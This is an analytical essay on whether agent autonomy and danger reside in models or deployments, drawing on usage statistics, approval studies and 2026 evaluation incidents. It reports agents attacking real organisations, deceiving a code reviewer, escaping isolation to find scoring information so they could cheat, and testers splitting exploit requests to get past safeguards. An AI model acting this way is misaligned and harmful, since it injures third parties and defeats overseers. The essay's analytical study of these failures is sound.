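Anthropic believes there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. As part of its case, it contrasts METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly five hours, with the 99.9th-percentile turn length in Claude Code, which is about 42 minutes.

METR's five hours is how long the work takes a human, whereas the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent that did five hours of human work in 42 minutes would produce both figures with no overhang. METR's figure also depends on success in a test with nothing real at stake, whereas a turn in Claude Code counts whether or not the work succeeds, and it ends if the user steps in.

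Anthropic explains most of these differences and says in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across the two metrics. Yet in the main text it concludes that together they suggest people give models less freedom than the models can handle. That may be true, but this comparison can't show it. The 45-second median doesn't show that people are reluctant to give agents freedom either, if most requests are small tasks such as renaming a variable.

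### Approvals, interruptions and questions

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they do so over 40% of the time. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts this explanation and describes oversight as changing form rather than disappearing. Anthropic also bases some of its advice to lawmakers on this explanation.

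The approval curve covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. They may have differed from casual users from the start, so the curve could rise even if no one ever changed a setting. Interruptions are also ambiguous, because the users who interrupted were paying attention but many were not catching a mistake. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing context or a correction, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue.

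The model also limits its own independence. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains Claude to do this. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. Some stops have causes other than training. In 12% of cases the agent lacked a password or other access, which depends on its permissions, and Anthropic says that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the rest. The counts do not show whether Claude asked at the right moments.

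Anthropic concludes from this evidence that the autonomy agents exercise is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The evidence suggests that each has an effect. But Anthropic never varied one while holding the other two fixed, so it cannot estimate how much each contributed the way Wang and colleagues did for success rates.

The evidence on users also comes mostly from one product, whose design makes it easy to watch and interrupt. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, places them on Feng and colleagues' five levels. It found that two other products, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's browser, Comet, gave users no way to get involved once a task had begun. On business platforms, people are often closely involved in every step of designing an agent, but the finished agent then starts work by itself when an email arrives or a database changes.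 Six of the 30 products worked this way, with no one involved while the task ran. Users of these products can neither approve actions nor interrupt them, so they cannot move from approving to interrupting as they gain experience.

### What a model provider can see of its customers' agents

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, and Claude labelled each one from its context. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67% of calls) than in the simplest (87%).

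Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported a person where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. That bound does not account for review Anthropic cannot see, since the customer's staff may later check the work of an agent that looks unsupervised in the data. The sample is also made up of calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that makes a thousand small edits counts a thousand times as much as an agent that sends one letter.

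Labels assigned by a model are hard to verify at this scale. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups run their own studies on its usage data, and Claude again answered the researchers' questions about each conversation. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* reports that badly worded questions can put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. One of the groups, METR, received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The sample included conversations from before and after a model release, so in principle it could be used to test the claim about smooth growth. But METR is studying how much time users save, and has published only preliminary results.

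A provider also has limited information about how its model is used. Anthropic has no reliable way to link one customer's requests into a session, and it could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered were real or simulated. It believes that many of the actions that looked riskiest were security tests. Approval is especially hard to observe. The developer of the online shop approves each command in deployment (b) and none in (d), but unless she refuses something or types a comment, the model can receive identical text in both.

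### Whether people read what they approve

Even when a provider can see that a person approved an action, it cannot tell from the record whether she read the request. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do examine at least some plans.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading, but an approval rate is poor evidence of that by itself. Suppose a share $d$ of the proposed commands is harmful. The user refuses harmful commands with probability $r$ and harmless ones with probability $f$. The share she refuses overall is

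$$R = d\,r + (1-d)\,f.$$

Suppose one command in a thousand is harmful and $R$ is 3%. A user who catches every harmful command would refuse 2.9% of the harmless ones, and a user who catches none would refuse 3.0%. Both users have the same approval rate, although only the first provides any protection.

Measuring $r$ means showing people a harmful command and seeing what they do. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while the classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

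Anthropic gives the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The counts are consistent with each other and with the percentages. Still, the company was reporting on its own product in a post announcing a new default. The testers worked in a prepared environment with no code of their own to lose, and a developer protecting her live shop might be more careful. The experiment also used clearly dangerous commands, which may have been easier for the classifier to catch. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went further than the user wanted. It usually identified the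 danger but misclassified the user as having consented. Anthropic wrote then that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

An independent experiment produced less one-sided results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved each action, some relied on automatic review, and some wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Manual approval therefore blocked about 6 points more than automatic review, the reverse of Anthropic's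 ranking, though the margins of error are wide enough that this gap could be chance. The people approving each action also saw only 18 prompts, which left little time for a habit to form.

The written rules in Yan's experiment were mostly cautious, with participants choosing "ask" for 114 of 140. But of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under those rules, participants had approved 133 when prompted. Someone who read only the rules would have expected much closer control of the agent.

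### Trust or habit

Approval seems to become a weaker safeguard with repetition. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 reviewers over time, each of whom had examined at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code were about a fifth less frequent in the last tenth of the reviews than in the first. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell.

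Anthropic describes the growth of automatic approval in Claude Code as a steady accumulation of trust. Yu and colleagues consider a similar explanation for their reviewers but favour habit, arguing that people who had learned to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less, however carefully she reads, and updates to the agents during the study may have improved their code. Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code and concede that they cannot rule out earned trust.

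Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when a deadline was near. Some prompts also give even an attentive user too little information to judge the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not reveal what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` authorises everything in that script.

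### Identical settings, different oversight

*Nominal oversight* is the oversight that the settings require, and *effective oversight* is the chance that somebody notices and stops an action that should not go ahead. Suppose two developers run deployment (b) with the same model and identical settings files. One reads every command, while the other is on her sixtieth prompt of the afternoon and no longer paying close attention. Both have granted the agent the same autonomy, and both deployments would get the same score under Cihon and colleagues' code inspection. But a command that deletes the customer records is much more likely to run in the second deployment.

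A rating based on a deployment's documentation would miss this difference. The example also partly answers the question, left open in the first section, of whether approving a command unread still counts as involvement. The developer is involved in that the agent has to wait for her, but if she would have approved anything, her approval has no influence on what the agent does.

Oversight can also become more effective when people do less of it. By Anthropic's figures, replacing inattentive approvers with a good classifier cuts the share of harmful commands that get through from 86% to 11%. Anthropic counted automatic approval in February, before auto mode existed, so a similar count today would combine sessions that a classifier checks with sessions that nobody checks. It would also include people who chose neither, because auto mode is now the default.

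*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that a firm claiming human approval as a control should have to prove the approval is real. The evidence would include how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the prompt shows them the consequences. The firm would also plant incorrect proposals, block the actions from taking effect, and count how many of the proposals its reviewers catch. A model provider could do this in its own products, as Anthropic did with the testers. Only the customer can do it for an agent the customer has built on the API, because the provider doesn't know who, if anyone, approves the agent's actions.

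## When a model does not keep to the limits it is given

A model, like an inattentive approver, can make an agent more independent in practice than its configuration specifies. Some of the limits in a configuration hold only because the model respects them. The deployment view's assumption that a configuration fixes how independently an agent acts is therefore true only if those limits hold.

Suppose the developer of the online shop sets up deployment (c), the sealed environment, but forgets to disconnect the network. She instructs the agent to work only on the copy of the project. One model finds that it can reach the live shop, mentions this in its report and repairs the copy. Another needs a file that the copy lacks and takes it from the live shop. Both models have the same harness, permissions and oversight, but the one that takes the file exercises more autonomy than she meant to grant.

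Her instruction is a *stated limit*, which works only if the model follows it. Disconnecting the network would be an *enforced limit*, which doesn't depend on the model's compliance but must hold against anything the model tries. Defenders of the model view can therefore argue that a trained tendency to stay within scope, like the habit of stopping to ask, is the model's own contribution to how autonomously it acts. Testing this requires changing the model while keeping the configuration fixed.

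### Different models under the same limits

Such a comparison has to separate how well a model keeps to its limits from how capable it is. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra acted outside its scope in independent tests, and that it is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

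A test that counted only completed attacks could make such a skilled model look less restrained than it is. Suppose two models each attempt an unrequested attack in 30% of runs, but one nearly always succeeds and the other succeeds one time in five. The first would complete an attack in almost 30% of runs and the second in 6%, although they are equally restrained.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, produced an unplanned comparison of models in July 2026. It had run seven models a total of 122 times on a hacking exercise with live internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including unsuccessful attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and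 to deceive the person reviewing the code, who rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had more runs than Sol, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. AISI gives the number of runs for each model and says that 10 runs included such actions, one of them Sol's. The other figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
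|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and Sol is weak evidence that one is more prone to such actions than the other, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. Fisher's exact test, which assumes independent runs, gives about a 2% chance of a gap this large if the two models were equally prone. The absence of incidents among the other five models is also weak evidence that they are less prone, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model as prone as Mythos 5 would have no incidents in nine runs about one time in eight.

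AISI had placed the agents in a sandbox to protect its own systems, and none of them tried to break out. But it had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, programs that detect and block dangerous hacking. It had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the exercise could not be solved within its scope, though other agents overstepped even with correct instructions.

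These conditions differ from those in public products, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world. The comparison is therefore evidence of how these models behave in a permissive test. It does not measure how often a customer's coding agent would behave this way, and the ranking could change if the classifiers were turned on.

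### The Hugging Face incident

Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, and the agents had reduced safeguards. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they got past both restrictions.

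OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on it.

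OpenAI's explanation rests partly on the tasks and on how long the agents could reason. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), and some were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The task is part of neither the model nor the deployment configuration, so even a full description of both would leave out something that affects whether an agent oversteps. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for much longer than its products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe their environment.

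Oversight failed as well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June, for example, an alert led staff to unexpected activity by agents in an earlier run of the same test, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

The rest of the explanation lies in how the model was trained. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent, and some of its training tasks had faults that blocked the intended solution. When the model completed such a task by tampering with systems outside its scope, it could still receive a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run. So the model already had some tendency to exceed its limits before the July test.

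Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training, but their findings about the agents' conduct are consistent with this account. The instructions made clear that agents could attack their target only through one specified weakness. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and still took part. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it, so the tendency did not determine every agent's conduct.

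About 95% of the attacking agents used the research model and 5% used Sol. These shares alone don't show which model was more likely to attack, because one would also need to know how many of the tens of thousands of agents in the test ran on each. Wijk and colleagues also relied on Sol, which was itself under investigation, to analyse most of the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

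OpenAI's preliminary finding is that a production harness and system prompt can make such conduct far rarer, though its report names the product as ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another. If the finding holds, a model does not overstep at the same rate in every deployment, which limits how much of the conduct one can attribute to the weights. But a system prompt that tells an agent to stay within bounds is itself a stated limit, so any reduction it brings depends on how the model responds to it.

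### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. It later found a fourth, from January. In each case the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. The models ran without cyber classifiers, and the prompts did not specify which systems were in scope.

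Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often referred to the real internet as a simulation. In a later assessment, it says that it relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now attributes their conduct partly to biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and partly to recklessness. It also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. Both explanations can be true, since the open connection made the incidents possible, while biased reasoning and recklessness help explain why the models used it as they did.

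The models responded differently to evidence about their situation. During a test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the model was on the real internet, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

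These separate incidents did not put the models under identical conditions, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario to compare them. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, it is hard to predict what they would do to a real target. But Mythos 5 had also claimed to be in a simulation during the real incident.

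### Were the permissions misdescribed?

A defender of the deployment view can reply that the agents in these cases acted within their real permissions, which were wider than the written ones. The programmer Simon Willison takes a similar position on AISI's tests. He finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and the classifiers were disabled.

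The reply works best for Anthropic's tests. Rating them as sealed environments would have meant rating a configuration that did not exist. The connection was open and nobody stopped the agent, so the tests were closer to deployment (d) than to (c), and inspecting the actual network settings in the manner of Cihon and colleagues could have revealed this. But correcting the description does not remove the difference between models. In Anthropic's simulated version, the rates were 80% and 30% in the same scenario.

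AISI's case is different because AISI knew that its agents had internet access but misjudged what they would do with it. AISI says that it had considered the risk acceptable with earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. An accurate list of permissions would not have corrected this mistake. The reply also relies on an ambiguity in "permission", which can mean what an agent is able to reach or what its operator has authorised it to do. A shop assistant with a key to the stockroom can take the stock home, but the key does not authorise her to.

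The Hugging Face incident is the hardest for the reply to explain, because OpenAI had set up real barriers and the agents defeated them. One could count everything the agents managed to reach as part of their permissions, but then a sandbox's permissions would depend on the model inside it, since a barrier that confines a weak model may not confine a strong one. A full description of a configuration would have to name the model, and the deployment view would become the view that autonomy belongs to the model and its deployment together.

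For a given task, let $e$ be the probability that an agent finds a usable way past its limits, and $v$ the probability that it takes that way once it has found one. The probability that model $m$ oversteps in configuration $d$ is then

$$P(m,d) = e(m,d)\,v(m,d).$$

If a barrier is secure, $e$ is zero and the model's restraint makes no difference, so the deployment view is right about such barriers. When a connection is open, by design or by mistake, $e$ is close to 1 and the outcome depends almost entirely on $v$. In the Hugging Face incident, both factors depended on the model, because it had both the skill to get out and the tendency to use that skill.

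How well oversight works can also depend on the model being overseen. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated, though they caught the other incidents. A configuration that includes automatic monitoring may therefore oversee one model effectively but not another.

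OpenAI's decisions suggest that it does not expect better configurations to solve the whole problem. After the Hugging Face incident, it tightened the security of its research systems and stopped all use of the research model and the models derived from it. The shutdown alone would be weak evidence, since OpenAI never meant to release that model. But the company also plans to change how it trains its most capable models, by discouraging unsafe conduct in more kinds of task and setting thresholds at which such conduct during training requires a response.

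## Whether danger can be judged from the weights alone

When OpenAI stopped all use of its research model after the Hugging Face incident, its decision applied to the weights, whatever harness they ran in. A company makes a similar decision when it considers a model too dangerous to publish. Danger is different from autonomy, since an unsupervised calculator agent is highly autonomous but harmless, and a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon can be dangerous with no autonomy. But people disagree about whether danger belongs to the model or its deployment, much as they do about autonomy. Mistakes about danger can be harder to correct, because nobody can take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

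### The argument from missing context

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety are not meaningful until we specify where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, but an honest colleague could write the same words. The harm comes from the attachment, which the person requesting the email does not have to show to the model. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write any emails.

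The argument has five steps:

1. Whether a model's output does harm often depends on facts outside the request, such as what the attachment contains.
2. Someone who wants to misuse the model can withhold those facts.
3. The model then gets the same text from honest and dishonest users, so it has to help both or refuse both.
4. For most useful tasks, refusing both costs too much.
5. So a model cannot reliably prevent its own misuse, and the main defences have to be somewhere else, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

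Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disinformation and biology. A model that never wrote anything false could still accurately summarise news stories for someone who then presented them misleadingly. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

They limit the argument mainly to misuse, which for them includes students cheating on homework. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures, which they do not analyse in full. They also make exceptions for child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text, which are a problem whatever anyone does with them. At first they included intimate images made without consent, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented.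 They now treat such images as an example of their rule, and add that many developers reasonably choose to refuse all nudity. The correction shows how much the argument depends on step 4. A model lacks information about consent just as it lacks information about attachments, but refusing every nude image does society much less harm than refusing every email.

Step 2 is weaker for agents than for the chatbots that most people used in early 2024. An agent that runs a whole phishing campaign has to set up the fake web page and collect the passwords, so it has more information about the purpose of the work than a model asked to write a single email. An attacker can still hide her purpose by dividing the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, describes work by the firm Trajectory Labs. Its testers spent about 74 hours trying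 to get Fable 5.1 to produce working *exploits*, programs that use a security flaw to attack a system. They never succeeded with Fable alone. In ten sessions they split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without showing Fable the target or the overall aim. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical parts. When the testers stated the aim, Fable's safeguards blocked the request.

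This supports step 3, but hiding the context took a lot of manual work, because the testers had to plan the attack, divide it up and put the pieces together themselves. The more of an attack someone delegates to an agent, the more information about it the agent needs, so an attacker who wants the benefit of autonomy gives the model a better chance to refuse.

Instead of splitting the work, an adversary can lie. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that most safety systems infer the context from the request itself, where an adversary can easily invent it. The paper proposes that providers verify who their users are, for instance by checking their institutional affiliation. This could supply some of the missing context when the provider keeps the weights and customers use the model over the internet. It offers no protection once someone has the weights on their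 own computer.

The argument also leaves out that a model can be safe because it is too weak to help. A model that cannot write a coherent email is of no use to a phisher in any deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor leave room for this when they discuss red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They think it is pointless to ask red teams whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. They would rather have early warning of what the newest models allow attackers to do, such as automating every stage of a cyberattack. Providing that warning requires comparing models, even if the comparison also needs good harnesses.

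Some of their factual judgements are now out of date. They wrote that information about making pathogens was easy to find online and that the hard parts were in the laboratory. Anthropic now treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training, although it says it cannot be fully confident that the model has reached that level. If it has, access to the model matters more than they thought, though a biologist and a bioterrorist can still ask it the same question.

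The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied two months later in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He agrees with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and at other times on the system around it or the context of use. He objects to blanket statements that exclude either kind of intervention. Narayanan and Kapoor's title is such a statement, but in the text they say that training models to refuse harmful requests is not useless. The two essays also address different questions, so O'Keefe can be right that changing a model sometimes reduces danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor can be right that inspecting a model seldom shows how much danger there is. Better brakes, for example, make a car safer on nearly every road, but nobody can tell from the brakes whether a particular journey will be safe.

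### Judging a component before anyone knows its use

Engineers in older industries have long dealt with this problem. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes *downstream* safety, which assesses a system in its context of use, from *upstream* safety, which assesses a general-purpose model before its uses are known. Its example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. Assessing the robot by itself would not show which protection it needs.

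Car makers sometimes assess a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. The term for such a part in their safety standard is *safety element out of context*. McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult even for an electric motor, because a car might have a motor at each wheel, one at each front wheel and another on the rear axle, or motors only at the back. Analysing every arrangement is more work than analysing the one a manufacturer builds. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, and its users can adapt it after release.

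They therefore doubt that anyone can assess a general capability as a risk in its own right. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, lists a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself. McDermid and colleagues say that this ability could lead to many kinds of harm or be used for something harmless, such as producing pictures of cats. They make a similar point about *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In published tests, jailbreaks succeed at rates in the tens of percent, whereas safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. Whether the jailbreak rate is acceptable depends on what a successful jailbreak lets someone do.

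Developers can try to avoid the problem with an upstream argument for *inability*, meaning that a model could not cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting. This is a claim about the weights, but it covers every deployment. McDermid and colleagues are unsure how strong such an argument can be when nobody fully understands how the model works. Red teaming can find a setting in which the model is dangerous, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists.

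They want to keep upstream assessment because tests of a model can reveal types of failure that engineers should look for in each application. They also say that some dangers, such as the theft of model weights, extend beyond any one application. They compare these dangers to what aviation engineers call *particular risks*, such as an engine bursting and cutting an aircraft's power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. An engineer who looked only at the aircraft's planned use, with each system working or failing separately, could miss this risk.

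### One model, two ratings

Much of the dispute turns on which deployments a judgement has to cover. Let $D(m,c)$ be the danger of model $m$ in configuration $c$, with the defences elsewhere in society held fixed. A provider that hosts a model can decide which configurations to permit. If $P$ is the set of permitted configurations, the *hosted rating* is

$$H(m) = \max_{c \in P} D(m,c).$$

If the provider publishes the weights, or somebody steals them, its rules no longer apply to those copies. The *released rating* has to cover the set $B$ of all configurations that someone could plausibly build:

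$$R(m) = \max_{c \in B} D(m,c).$$

Here is an example with invented ratings out of 10. The provider permits the first two configurations but not the third.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1 | 1 |
| Agent that needs approval for each action | 2 | 4 |
| Unsupervised agent with network access | 8 | 5 |
| **Hosted rating** | **2** | **4** |
| **Released rating** | **8** | **5** |

Model A has a hosted rating of 2 and a released rating of 8, although its weights are the same in both cases. Model B is more dangerous to host, perhaps because it hides risky steps in requests that look harmless, but Model A is more dangerous to publish. So which model is more dangerous depends on how people will get access to them.

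The released rating partly supports the model view. Once we have settled what belongs in $B$, each model has a single rating that applies to every copy of its weights, and a regulator could assign that rating without knowing who will run the model. But the rating is the maximum of the danger ratings of individual deployments. Model A is rated 8 because of what an unsupervised agent with network access could do with it, not because the stored weights are dangerous by themselves.

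A maximum also ignores frequency. Model A's released rating is 8 whether one user in a million builds the unsupervised agent or everybody does. Ignoring frequency makes sense for an engineered pandemic, where a single case would be a catastrophe, but less sense for phishing, where the total harm depends on how many people send the emails and how good the recipients' filters are.

### Who has the weights, and what they can build

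The set $B$ differs between a student and a government laboratory, and Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons reflect this. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can give a well-resourced team help with new weapons that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so its judgement of the weights depends on assumptions about who uses the model.

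The user's skill matters as well as money. Anthropic's red teams found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes gave doses that turned out to be guesses, or made scaling errors of tenfold or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others carried them into later steps. A danger rating based on tests with experts may therefore be too high for novices, and tests with novices may miss what an expert could achieve.

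Someone may also build a better harness after the tests are over. Testers can try only some of the configurations in $B$, so the highest danger they find, if they measure it correctly, is a lower bound on the released rating. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, which gives a model credit for up to 16 steps towards a working exploit, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8, and 12.6 when the harness told it to keep trying each time it stopped early. The earlier comparisons of harnesses found much larger differences, so a developer that tests only a basic harness could seriously underestimate what others will do with the weights.

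Even the developer may build something new with a model after the model is rated. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added an appendix on *dots*, always-on agents powered by the same model, to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI could update the card because it knew about the new product, but nobody would necessarily do so for an agent that a stranger built from published weights.

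People who have the weights can also change them by training the model further, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that attackers can easily get round a model's safety training even without doing so. The released rating therefore has to cover altered copies, which makes it harder to say that it describes one particular set of weights. Anthropic partly accounts for such changes by testing a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards, because refusals would otherwise lower the scores. It found that even this version sometimes refused.

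Measuring a model's danger correctly is difficult. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts (98%) on flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. But the test used only the part of the browser that runs scripts, without its sandbox and some other defences. The result is good evidence of the model's skill, but an attacker would presumably succeed less often against a complete, updated browser. Testers can therefore overestimate danger by using a weak target, as well as underestimate it by using a weak harness.

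### Limits that a provider cannot enforce

Model A's hosted rating of 2 depends on customers using only the permitted configurations. The provider can enforce this in its own app, where it controls the approval prompt. But when a customer builds an agent on its API, the provider usually cannot tell whether a person is approving the agent's actions. If a script approves them, the customer has in practice built the unsupervised agent, and the hosted rating should also be 8 unless another safeguard intervenes.

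A provider can still inspect the text that passes through its servers, which may be why the extra safeguards on Fable 5.1 block tasks in risky subjects rather than unsupervised work in general. A classifier that recognises a request for an exploit can stop it in any harness, including one the provider has never seen. Providers can also review an account's history. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than building safety into the model, because an investigator can examine hundreds of requests together and may know about an actual attack. They add that the risk of suspension or prosecution might deter some people. So a hosted model can be less dangerous than a published one even if its provider cannot see every configuration.

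These advantages last only as long as the weights stay with the provider. Anthropic lists security against theft among its protections for models at CB-1. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced stricter isolation for Astra and encrypts its *checkpoints*, the saved copies of its weights. Neither measure changes what an ordinary customer can do, but both make sense because someone who stole the weights could run the model in configurations that OpenAI would never permit. A released rating therefore matters even for a model that nobody plans to publish.

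### Comparing with what people can already do

As with capacity, a worst-case rating can be high for reasons that have little to do with the model. For example, someone could write a harness that already contains a complete cyberattack and uses the model only to tell the time. To find out what the model contributes, we have to compare what people can do with it to what the same people could do without it.

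Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference *marginal risk*. Let $R(m,r)$ be the worst that a group with resources $r$ could do using any of its tools, including the model, and $R_0(r)$ the worst it could do with the tools it already has. The added danger is then

$$A(m,r) = R(m,r) - R_0(r).$$

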